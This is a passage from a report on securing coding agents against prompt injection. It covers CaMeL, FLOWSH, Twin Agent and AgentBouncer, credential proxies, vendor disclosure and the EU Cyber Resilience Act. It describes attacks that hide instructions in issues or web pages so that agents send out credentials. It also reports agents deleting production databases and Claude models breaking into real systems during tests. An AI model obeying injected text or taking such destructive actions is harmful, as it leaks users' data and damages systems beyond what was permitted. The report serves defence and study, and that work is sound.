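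Invariant Labs proposes limiting each session to one repository. Ordinary code can enforce this by comparing the repository named in each call with the one in the previous call, so the rule works even if the model is completely fooled. The company sells a product that does this and says it preserves full functionality, but a developer whose change affects both the shop's website and a separate payment service would need two sessions. The rule also covers only GitHub calls, so an agent with a shell or an e-mail tool could still send data out through those.

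GitHub (2025) later began scanning for secrets in MCP tool calls that involve public repositories. This can catch a leaked API key, but not a salary or a plan to move abroad, because those don't match any pattern a scanner could look for.

### Why coding work tends to need all three

Most companies keep their source code private. To change it, an agent often has to read bug reports, documentation and other people's packages, and it may need the network to install those packages or publish its work. Willison describes an attack on Google's Antigravity that exploited this combination. The security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page that looked like an integration guide, which programmers routinely read. Gemini then collected credentials and code from the developer's project and sent them out through the built-in browser.

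In Meta's own example, a coding agent may change internal systems, but a filter removes any material whose authors aren't trusted. This design would suit an agent that tidies up the company's own code, but the filter would also remove the customer's report about the login bug.

An agent may need all three properties, but not at the same time. Meta allows an agent to start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. For the login bug, the agent could first read documentation and download packages. The harness would then cut off the network, except for its own connection to the model, and give the agent the issue and the shop's code. The thief could still mislead the agent but would receive nothing from its machine.

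This arrangement is awkward if the agent needs another package halfway through. Someone also still has to review the code, because the thief could get the agent to hide a function in the finished patch that copies customer data. If the shop deployed the patch, the theft would take place later on the shop's own server.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), lets an agent use private data, untrusted content and outgoing messages in one task but controls how they combine. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL builds on a design he proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model chooses the tool calls without ever reading untrusted content, and a quarantined model that can't call any tools reads that content instead.

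Suppose the developer asks the agent to summarize issue 482 and e-mail the summary to a colleague, Dana, whose address is in the request. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
issue   = get_issue(482)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize the login problem", issue)
send_email(to="dana@shop.example", body=summary)
```

CaMeL then works as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the whole plan from the developer's request, before anything has fetched the issue.
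2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. The quarantined model reads the issue and returns a summary. If the thief's text misleads it, the summary may be wrong, but the plan stays the same.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. The summary inherits the issue's label because it was derived from the issue.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that allow or deny the call.

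Suppose the shop's policy allows an e-mail only if the address comes from a trusted source and the recipient may read the contents. The developer supplied Dana's address, and Dana may read the shop's issues, so the interpreter sends the message.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to send the server's error log to the engineer named in the issue. The privileged model can't see the name, so its plan has the quarantined model extract the address. The thief has put their own address in the issue. The address is labeled as coming from issue 482, so the policy blocks the e-mail or asks the developer for approval. The check doesn't depend on whether the address looks suspicious, so it would also stop an e-mail to an honest engineer.

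Separating the two models would not have been enough here, because the plan was exactly what the developer had asked for and the thief changed only a value in it. Even with the labels, the thief can put false statements into a summary that Dana will read.

### What CaMeL costs, and where it leaks

AgentDojo, the benchmark most often used to test CaMeL, contains 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel), along with attacks planted in the results of tool calls. CaMeL's inventors wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests confirm the security but show a high price:

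- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. The paper's own system completed 59.
- Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 41.5% to zero and completed tasks from 61.9% to 30.9%. They allowed fewer retries than the original paper, which had reported about 35%.

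Both papers propose rival designs, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. CaMeL also seems to reduce stronger models' performance less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

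That smaller figure is probably too low for a complete CaMeL system, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies and so measured only the effect of planning ahead. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the policies on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's banking section.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. This is a problem for debugging, which consists largely of responding to unexpected findings. In the web shop, a test might show that the login fails because of an expired cookie rather than the password code. An ordinary agent would then open the cookie code, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that.

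CaMeL's protection also has gaps. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and policies that often ask for approval cause the same fatigue as any other prompts. Garby and colleagues also found that the interpreter can fail to label data that reveals a secret. It marks a variable as secret if the plan changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. If the plan skips that branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the branch was skipped. This looks difficult to exploit because an attacker normally can't write the plan, but it means CaMeL's labels aren't fully reliable.

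Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL with computer-checked security theorems. In the banking tasks, it was about as useful as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

A more practical gap appears when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrating agent fetched job applicants' data from a database and asked another agent to e-mail a summary. Each agent used CaMeL. The orchestrator handled an attacker's instruction in the database as untrusted data, but then included it in its request to the other agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and e-mailed the applicants' data to the attacker. OpenAI's pipeline had a similar flaw because one Codex run could leave instructions for the next. The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached.

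With that change, no attacks succeeded in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. But GPT-5.5 had also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. For such a model, CaMeL adds protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and the benchmark's fixed attacks are evidently too weak to measure that.

### Tracking information through shell commands

CaMeL uses a form of information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and checks the labels before acting on the data. One label might show whether a value is trusted, and another might list who may read it. When a program combines values, the result is trusted only if every input was, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. For example, if the developer, the customer and Dana may read the report, but only the developer and Dana may read the server log, then only those two may read a summary of both.

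Microsoft's FIDES applies this technique to agents that choose each step as they go, which makes it more flexible than a fixed plan but more expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares CaMeL and FIDES on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The two were about equally useful, but CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token use, while FIDES added 29.6 times because it resent the whole history to the planning model at every step. FIDES has a mathematical proof for its particular agent loop, but according to Garby and colleagues, it deliberately doesn't track secrets through decisions that depend on them.

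A coding agent's shell is harder to control than a tool for sending e-mail, because a single command can start many programs, and nobody can reliably predict what they will do. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, present a prototype shell from Microsoft that observes each command instead:

1. The command starts with the label of everything the model has read so far.
2. The command runs in a sandbox. A monitor in the operating system records which files it opens, and a proxy records which sites it contacts. Their labels are added to the command's label.
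3. Before a network request leaves the machine, the proxy checks the combined label and blocks the request if the policy doesn't allow it.
4. File changes go into a temporary layer. If they break the policy, the user can accept or discard them all together.
5. Each changed file keeps its label, so a later session still knows that the file depends on untrusted content.

If ⊔ stands for combining labels as described above, a command's label is:

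label(command) = label(model's input) ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of sites contacted

In the tested policy, a request may leave if its label is trusted or if the destination is allowed to read the data. For the web shop, that would work out like this:

| What the agent has read | Request to an outside site |
|---|---|
| Only the shop's own private code | Allowed, because no stranger could have influenced the request |
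| Only issue 482 | Allowed, because there is nothing private to leak |
| Both | Blocked, unless the site may read the code or the user approves |

FLOWSH applies Willison's condition to each action instead of to the whole session. The agent can have access to private data, untrusted content and a network connection, as long as it doesn't use them together in a dangerous way.

### How much the privileged model may learn

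Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarizes a paper by researchers from IBM, Invariant Labs, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organizations. Its patterns improve security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Several designs of this kind differ mainly in how much untrusted information reaches the part that can act:

| Design | What the privileged model learns from issue 482 | Effect on the bug fix |
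|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | Nothing | It doesn't know what to fix |
| Plan first | Nothing before it has written the plan | It can't easily respond to surprises |
| Fixed answers | A yes or no, or a choice from a list | It can sort the issue but rarely has enough detail to fix the bug |
| Short hints | A few words at each step | It can often fix the bug, but a hint could carry an attack |

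In Twin Agent, the system by Hu and colleagues, an "Explore Agent" reads the issue but can't run commands. It sees what a second agent, the "Safe Agent", has done so far and can send that agent a hint of up to 100 characters for the next step. A detector screens each hint, and the Safe Agent never sees the issue itself.

The researchers tested this on 232 real GitHub issues with malicious instructions added, so the test is the closest one to the login bug. An unprotected agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed the malicious instructions 97.0% of the time. Strict separation prevented every attack but fixed no bugs. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and also prevented every attack.

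Hu and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack. They optimized short malicious hints and made the Explore Agent copy them word for word. The attack succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%). None of the 11 successful attacks worked again in five reruns each, so chance evidently plays a large part. But an attacker can make many attempts. If each independently has a 4.7% chance of success, 20 malicious reports have about a 62% chance of producing at least one success.

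The paper calls Twin Agent secure by design but acknowledges that the design has no formal guarantee. It relies on the observation that short injections rarely fool current models. The coding version treats only the issue as untrusted. The Safe Agent reads the project directly, so malicious instructions in a README file or a library would reach it.

### Credentials, allowed sites and disposable machines

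Development teams can use simpler limits without redesigning the whole agent. One is to keep credentials outside the sandbox and have a proxy add them to the agent's requests, as in the web shop's divided pipeline. A malicious package can then search every file and environment variable in the sandbox without finding them. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that blocks sensitive file paths and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The model can't override these restrictions because the operating system enforces them.

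A misled agent can still use a credential that it can't see. If the proxy adds the token to every request for the shop's cloud provider, the agent could send a request that deletes the customer database. The proxy must also limit the operations, for example by allowing the agent to read this project's issues and nothing else. Defaults also matter. Sophos notes that the agent OpenClaw can run tool calls in separate containers, but only if the user turns this on.

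Network allowlists have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues point out that fetching a public web page is harmless unless the requested address contains a secret. The site receives the address even if the agent is only reading the page. They cite a case in which OpenAI agents wrote to a public wiki although they were allowed only to read the web. The leak through Hugging Face's download counts also used an approved site.

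As in the attack on Claude Cowork, the thief may also have an account on an approved site. FLOWSH doesn't fully solve this either, because it gives all of GitHub one label and can't distinguish the shop's project from the thief's. A company could run its own server with approved copies of packages and block the public registry. This would close the registry route, but developers would have to wait for new packages.

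Running each task on a disposable machine limits how long an attack lasts, because deleting the machine afterward removes any malicious hooks, altered settings or false notes that the agent left behind. Deleting it doesn't recover stolen data, and the agent's patch may still be malicious.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents also cause damage that nobody planned. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) cites reports of coding agents that deleted production databases or tried to wipe users' entire systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A working network block would have prevented the break-ins, whatever the models believed about their surroundings.

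Defences designed only against prompt injection can miss this kind of harm. In its tested configuration, FLOWSH lets the agent send private data anywhere as long as no untrusted content has influenced the agent. This policy blocks data theft through prompt injection, but it doesn't stop an agent from uploading the customer list by mistake. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter policy would catch such mistakes, though it would probably require more approvals.

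### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

One objection to all these limits is that they prevent the agent from doing the work people want it for. Kim and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a shell, and on 17 office and project tasks. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker completely controls the model's output as soon as it has read the malicious text. In the runs below, nobody was available to approve anything:

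| Restriction | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Office and project tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 77.9% | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Sandbox modelled on Claude Code's | 64.8% | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 2.2% | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| FLOWSH | 61.8% | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

The objection is clearly right about the strict sandbox, which made the agent almost useless in the shell. The ordinary sandbox did well considering how simple it is. All three successful attacks on it used the same weakness, an editor task file that the agent was allowed to write.

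FLOWSH's restrictions hindered the agent mainly on tasks that met Willison's condition. The agent completed all 24 runs of office and project tasks that involved only trusted content or only public data, but just 6 of 27 runs that combined untrusted content with private data. When a person was available to approve blocked actions, it completed 21 of those 27, with about 2.5 approval requests per completed task.

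Kim and colleagues emphasize a more flattering result. With approvals available, FLOWSH completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench runs and needed 0.4 approvals per completed task. The loosest sandbox completed 77.5% but needed 9.7 approvals per completed task, because it required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. The reduction in approvals probably won't carry over to the web shop, because the researchers had labelled the Terminal-Bench files as trusted and public, so FLOWSH had nothing private to protect. Fixing a customer's bug in private code is more like the 27 difficult runs. The simulated approver also never made a mistake, unlike Anthropic's testers.

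Some of the lost usefulness comes from the prototype rather than the idea. FLOWSH stops every program when a command ends, which caused 21 of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs with approvals because those tasks needed a background server. If all 21 had succeeded, FLOWSH would have completed about 76% of runs, close to the rate for the loosest sandbox. It also made tasks take 17–34% longer.

A weaker form of protection lets agents keep more of their usefulness. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge the operations that a command requests from the operating system, such as deleting a file or opening a connection, before they take effect. It can stop a tool that checks a patch as promised but also secretly deletes a system file. A coding agent completed 72.9% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, while the success rate of 340 attacks fell from 99.4% to 10.6%.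 But about one attack in ten still succeeded, and the test used only a fixed set of attacks. AgentBouncer is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the shop's cloud credentials off the agent's machine.

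## What vendors should do before and after release

A sandbox protects users only if the vendor turns it on by default and fixes it when someone finds a way to escape it. The flaws already found in agents and MCP servers suggest which vendor practices matter most, from the first design to the months after a fix.

### Before release

The first step is to write a threat model, a document that states who might attack the product, what they can change, what the product must protect, and what it leaves to the user. If Anthropic's had listed the author of a newly cloned project as an attacker, its engineers would have had to ask what Claude Code reads from the folder before the user is asked whether to trust it. That question leads to both startup flaws that Check Point found. The evidence for threat models is mostly hindsight of this kind, because nobody seems to have compared vendors that write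 them with vendors that don't. A threat model can also be wrong. Cursor at first rejected the DuneSlide reports because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers.

The document should also say how long a trust decision lasts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US agencies CISA and NSA, the UK's NCSC and their counterparts in Canada and New Zealand, warns that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can later exploit "a stale 'allow' decision". Codex's lasting trust in the Downloads folder, where any website can save a file, had the same weakness.

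The vendor then has to set the agent's default permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access its task needs. According to the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to their public and private repositories. A token limited to one repository would have kept the user's salary out of the public Pacman project. The evidence for restricting access is better than for any other practice before release. In the FLOWSH tests, an ordinary sandbox stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, which gives vendors a reason to ship loose defaults.

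Vendors test their models heavily against prompt injection, but many of the worst flaws were in the harness. Wiz found GhostApproval by trying symbolic links, a decades-old attack technique, on one coding tool and then on five more. A vendor could build a hostile test project with such links, startup hooks, Git settings and an altered PATH. The vendor would block a release if anything ran before the user agreed, or if the agent changed a different file from the one shown in the permission prompt. Outside testers should add their own attacks, because they don't share the designers' assumptions. Marzouk found the IDEsaster flaws in about six months, so companies of this size can afford this kind of testing.

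Human review of AI-written code is the hardest of these practices to carry out, because agents write far more than people can read. Reviewers should concentrate on the code that makes trust decisions, such as path checks, permission prompts, sandbox limits and token checks. If that code made up 2% of GitHub's 800,000-line Copilot runtime, one person reading 400 lines an hour would need 40 hours to review it, compared with 2,000 hours for the whole runtime. This works only if the designers keep such code in a few separate files. Expert reviewers can still overlook a missing check, as happened with Cloudflare's OAuth library, so each security rule also needs an automated test.

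### After release

Researchers need a published address for reports and someone competent to answer them. Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, took 113 days to acknowledge Wiz's report. Anthropic answered in one day but rejected the report, and when Wiz later asked whether a new warning was connected to the report, Anthropic declined to comment in an automatic reply. A quick answer is of little use if nobody has reproduced the attack, so a vendor should have a second person check any report it plans to reject.

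Customers need to know when a fix exists. A CVE number lets a company's scanners match a flaw with the versions on its machines, and an advisory explains who was exposed and what to do. The NSA advises organizations to keep an inventory of their MCP software, including versions and patch history, and to follow CVEs and vendors' notices. A company that did all this could still have missed Claude Code's fix for Plugin4Shell, because it was unannounced.

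Automatic updates protect people who never read advisories. Amazon's fix for GhostApproval reached most users this way, although some company networks block such updates. A vendor that runs the model can also refuse connections from versions with a serious flaw. But automatic updates also deliver malicious releases, such as the tampered version of Cline, so the updater must verify what it downloads. Releasing an update to a small share of users first would limit the damage from a bad one.

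After each fix, the vendor should look for the same mistake elsewhere in its code. The evidence for this is strong, because outsiders so often found what the vendor had missed:

- Nizry found five more Git commands that ran before Claude Code's trust question after Anthropic had removed one.
- Meged got secrets out of Claude Code again after each of two patches.
- AWS protected some of Kiro's settings files, and Fishbein then used one that it had left open.
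- IBM shortened the life of Langflow's tokens but left the automatic login that issued them.

The US standards agency NIST asks for such a search in its Secure Software Development Framework and recommends removing a whole class of flaw before outsiders report the next case. A coding agent can do much of the searching if someone tests what it finds. Vendors should also read their competitors' advisories, because Manifold found similar Git flaws in seven agents.

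### How vendors responded

Vendors' practices have varied widely, even within one company. The times for GhostApproval run from Wiz's report to the fix, or to publication on 8 July 2026 if there was no fix. Bounties appear only where they are publicly known.

| Disclosure | First response | Repair | CVE, advisory or bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup flaws in Claude Code | Accepted | 19 days for one, two months for the other | CVEs and advisories |
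| IDEsaster, over ten products | Varied | Varied | 24 CVEs for more than 30 flaws, some advisories |
| Comment and Control: Anthropic, Google, GitHub | Accepted | Dates not public | Bounties from all three, no CVEs or advisories |
| Settings in Kiro's home folder: AWS | Accepted | By April 2026 | No CVE |
| Setup commands in Cursor's project copies | Closed as having no security impact | Three days for the trust prompt, sandbox gap left open | No advisory |
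| DuneSlide: Cursor | Declined, then reopened after three days | April 2026 | Two CVEs |
| GhostApproval: Amazon Q | Accepted | 83 days | CVE and advisory |
| GhostApproval: Google Antigravity | Accepted | 85 days | CVE under consideration in July |
| GhostApproval: Cursor | Accepted | 98 days by Wiz's dates | CVE |
| GhostApproval: Claude Code | Declined | Before the report, according to Anthropic | None |
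| GhostApproval: Augment | Acknowledged | None after 144 days | None |
| GhostApproval: Windsurf | Acknowledged | None after 128 days | None |
| MCP's stdio transport: Anthropic | Declined | Warning in the security policy after nine days | No CVE for MCP itself |
| Novee's pipeline attacks: Anthropic | Accepted, after first ruling out one part | Three patches in about three months | CVE and advisory for the last attack only |
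| Novee's pipeline attacks: Google | Accepted | Changed the default trust rules | CVE |
| Novee's pipeline attacks: OpenAI | Sandbox worked as intended | Changed its own workflow and the documentation | No CVE reported |
| Plugin4Shell: Anthropic, OpenAI | Accepted | Fixed by late September | No CVE or advisory by 18 September |

Wiz dates Cursor's GhostApproval fix to 5 June, but the fix shipped in version 3.0, which Ravia dates to April. The 98 days may therefore measure the wait for the CVE rather than for the fix. Repair times also aren't a fair way to rank vendors, since rewriting a warning is much easier than changing how an editor handles files.

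The table shows no clear link between an attack's potential harm and whether it got a CVE. Comment and Control could steal API keys through a comment or a title, but it got no CVE. AWS published a CVE for one way to make Kiro run code but not for another.

### Where the vendor's duty ends

Several vendors do not treat a reported issue as a vulnerability if the user approved the action. Anthropic rejected Wiz's report because the user had approved the edit, and OpenAI and Google gave much the same reason for declining another report about symbolic links.

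These vendors need some limit on which attacks from malicious folders count as flaws in the agent, because agents routinely run a project's own code. Otherwise, researchers could keep filing reports that no patch could resolve.

Consent covers only what the user could have understood, and Claude Code's prompt in GhostApproval named the wrong file. Wiz says most vendors treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it, though its own list shows three of six.

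A workable rule is that the vendor is responsible for any harm the user could not have foreseen from what the product displayed. The user is responsible for other harm if the safe choice was the default or at least as easy as the unsafe one.

| Case | Who is responsible under this rule |
|---|---|
| A prompt names the wrong file | The vendor |
| A program starts before the user answers the trust question | The vendor |
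| A vague trust question, with yes as the default, also starts the project's MCP servers | Mostly the vendor |
| The user approves a server after seeing its full start command | The user |
| The user asks the agent to run a stranger's tests | The user, though a sandbox should limit the damage |
| A pipeline copied from the vendor's example leaks a secret | The vendor |

Vendors later fixed several issues they had first ruled out of scope. Cursor fixed DuneSlide, and Anthropic closed the route by which Meged's unrestricted file reading could leak secrets. A later fix doesn't prove that the first judgment was wrong, because a vendor may make improvements it isn't obliged to make. Anthropic, for example, describes the link warning in Claude Code as hardening that came out of an internal review before Wiz's report.

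If a vendor rules a vulnerability report out of scope, it will usually not issue a CVE or warn customers about older versions. The vendor makes this ruling about its own product, so it has an incentive to define the scope narrowly. Publishing the threat model in advance would make it harder to narrow the scope after a report arrives.

### Whether silent repairs should get a CVE

VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that all three vendors paid bounties for Comment and Control but didn't assign a CVE or publish an advisory. According to securityv0 (2026), the vendors treated it as a set of product bugs. Paying a bounty doesn't oblige a vendor to publish, but it suggests that the vendor found the report valuable.

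Vendors have some reasonable arguments for leaving out the CVE. A vendor can repair a hosted service for everyone at once, so customers have nothing to install. The danger may also come from outside the product, such as from a customer's workflow file or, as OpenAI argued about NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack, from a compromised library. Prompt injection also fits the CVE format poorly, because an entry normally lists the affected versions and the version that fixes them, and no version of any agent is immune.

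But when vendors stay silent, people who update by hand or hold back new versions don't learn that they should hurry. A company whose API key was exposed for a month needs to know to replace it, even if the vendor has since repaired the service. Other vendors may have the same flaw and not know to look for it. The argument about hosted services is also weaker because, since 2024, Microsoft and Google Cloud have issued CVEs for critical flaws in their cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything.

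A flaw should probably get a CVE if an old version remains exploitable after the vendor has changed the code, as Claude Code's leak through download counts did. For a hosted service, an advisory is enough unless the flaw is critical, but the advisory should state when customers were exposed and which secrets to replace. A new sentence that fools the model needs neither a CVE nor an advisory. The vendor should add it to its published injection tests, together with the success rate.

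### What official bodies advise

| Body | Publication | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Secure Software Development Framework | Threat modeling, code review, secure defaults and a search for related flaws |
| CISA, NSA, the UK's NCSC and partners | Joint guidance on agents, May 2026 | Least privilege, isolation, gradual deployment and human approval of high-impact actions |
| NSA | Guidance on MCP, May 2026 | Sandboxed tools, filtered outgoing traffic, detailed logs and tracking of CVEs |
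| OWASP, a nonprofit for software security | Top 10 lists for agentic applications and for MCP | Attention to common risks, such as hijacked goals, tool poisoning and exposed tokens |
| CoSAI, an industry coalition | Paper on MCP security | Control of scope, clear trust boundaries and protection against misuse of agents |

Commercial vendors can ignore all of this advice unless a customer puts it into a contract. CoSAI's members also include several of the companies whose products are in question. Still, the documents agree on much, above all that nobody should rely on the model to protect itself.

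The joint guidance recommends agents "only" for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is stricter than most companies would like. An agent that edits the web shop's login code would almost certainly not qualify. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* highlights the guidance's advice to keep human approval for high-impact actions. This is sensible if approval requests are rare, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

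The NSA (2026) criticizes MCP for leaving authorization optional and for letting an approved server change its abilities without renewed consent. Following its advice to limit what tools can reach would have contained many of the attacks on MCP users. Some of its other advice would help less. It suggests signing MCP messages, which reveals tampering in transit, but the shop's tracker would correctly sign a message that contains the thief's bug report. It also suggests checking outputs for forbidden keywords, which an attacker can easily avoid. Its advice on sessions is partly out of date because MCP abolished sessions two months after the paper's release on 20 May.

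### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

In the European Union, some of this advice is becoming law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and applies to anyone who sells such products in the EU, including American companies. According to Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

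| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including secure design and vulnerability handling |

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the deadline for the final report. For a vulnerability it is 14 days after a fix is available, and for a severe incident it is one month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go through ENISA's platform to national response teams. They are not public advisories, but manufacturers must also inform affected users.

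Most of the flaws disclosed in coding agents would not trigger these deadlines, because "actively exploited" means that a malicious actor has used the flaw. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* found no evidence of such use of GhostApproval. If the tampered Cline release happened today, it would be more likely to trigger them, as a severe incident. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the reporting duty also covers products already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. But the duty starts only when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, and the traces of a prompt injection may exist only in a customer's logs.

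**Handling vulnerabilities.** From December 2027, manufacturers must track the components in their products, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. The Act also requires them to "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure", as quoted in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) policy*.

Once a fix is available, vendors have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected products. According to Ac6 Training, they may wait until users have had a chance to update, but only if publishing immediately would do more harm than good. The Act doesn't require a CVE number, but it will largely stop vendors from fixing flaws in the products it covers without disclosing them.

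A recital reproduced by Prighter lets manufacturers limit security updates to the latest version if users can move to it at no extra cost. This suits coding agents, which change almost daily, but a company that stays on an older version for stability may get no security fixes.

The hardest requirement for agents to meet may be that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Every vendor knows that its model sometimes follows a stranger's instructions. It is unclear whether that legally counts as a vulnerability and how low the risk would have to be. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission's guidance allows for some remaining risk, but a manufacturer may have to change a product's design or functions if it can't otherwise address a risk adequately. On that reading, a vendor could sell an agent with a fallible model but would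 have to limit what the agent can do when misled.

Technical standards may have to settle what vendors should do before and after release. Fermigier (2026) reports in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the EU had published no harmonized standards for the Act by September. Companies that follow such standards can presume they comply with the requirements the standards cover.

### How the Act reaches agents and open-source servers

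The Act covers software that users install, along with remote services that the manufacturer provides and the product needs. It mostly doesn't cover software that people use only over the internet. The Commission's guidance, which isn't legally binding, suggests roughly the following:

| Product | Probable position |
|---|---|
| A paid coding agent on the developer's machine | Covered, including the vendor's servers that it needs to work |
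| A free open-source agent through which the vendor sells access to its model | Covered, because the vendor earns money through another service |
| An agent that runs entirely on a website | Mostly not covered |
| A remote MCP server from an unrelated company | Mostly not covered |
| A local MCP server that costs money | Covered |
| A free MCP server by an individual who earns nothing from it | Not covered |
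| Free MCP libraries that a foundation maintains | Lighter duties, if the foundation counts as an open-source steward |

A steward is an organization that supports open-source software meant for commercial use without selling it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, could qualify as one. Stewards have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, but the Act exempts them from fines.

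Under the guidance, the vendor's build pipeline is not part of the product, even though an attack on the pipeline can reach every user. The Act would normally apply to such an attack only if it affects the product, for example if the attacker tampers with a release.

Products that were on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risk. Agents gain abilities so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long. However, Orrick notes that a substantial modification doesn't oblige the manufacturer to bring the whole product into compliance.

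The Act will affect open-source MCP servers mostly through the companies that build them into products. A manufacturer must check the components it uses and report any vulnerability it finds to whoever maintains them. A vendor that bundled the archived Postgres server with an agent would be responsible for the security of the combined product. A developer who downloaded the same server directly from npm would not get that protection.
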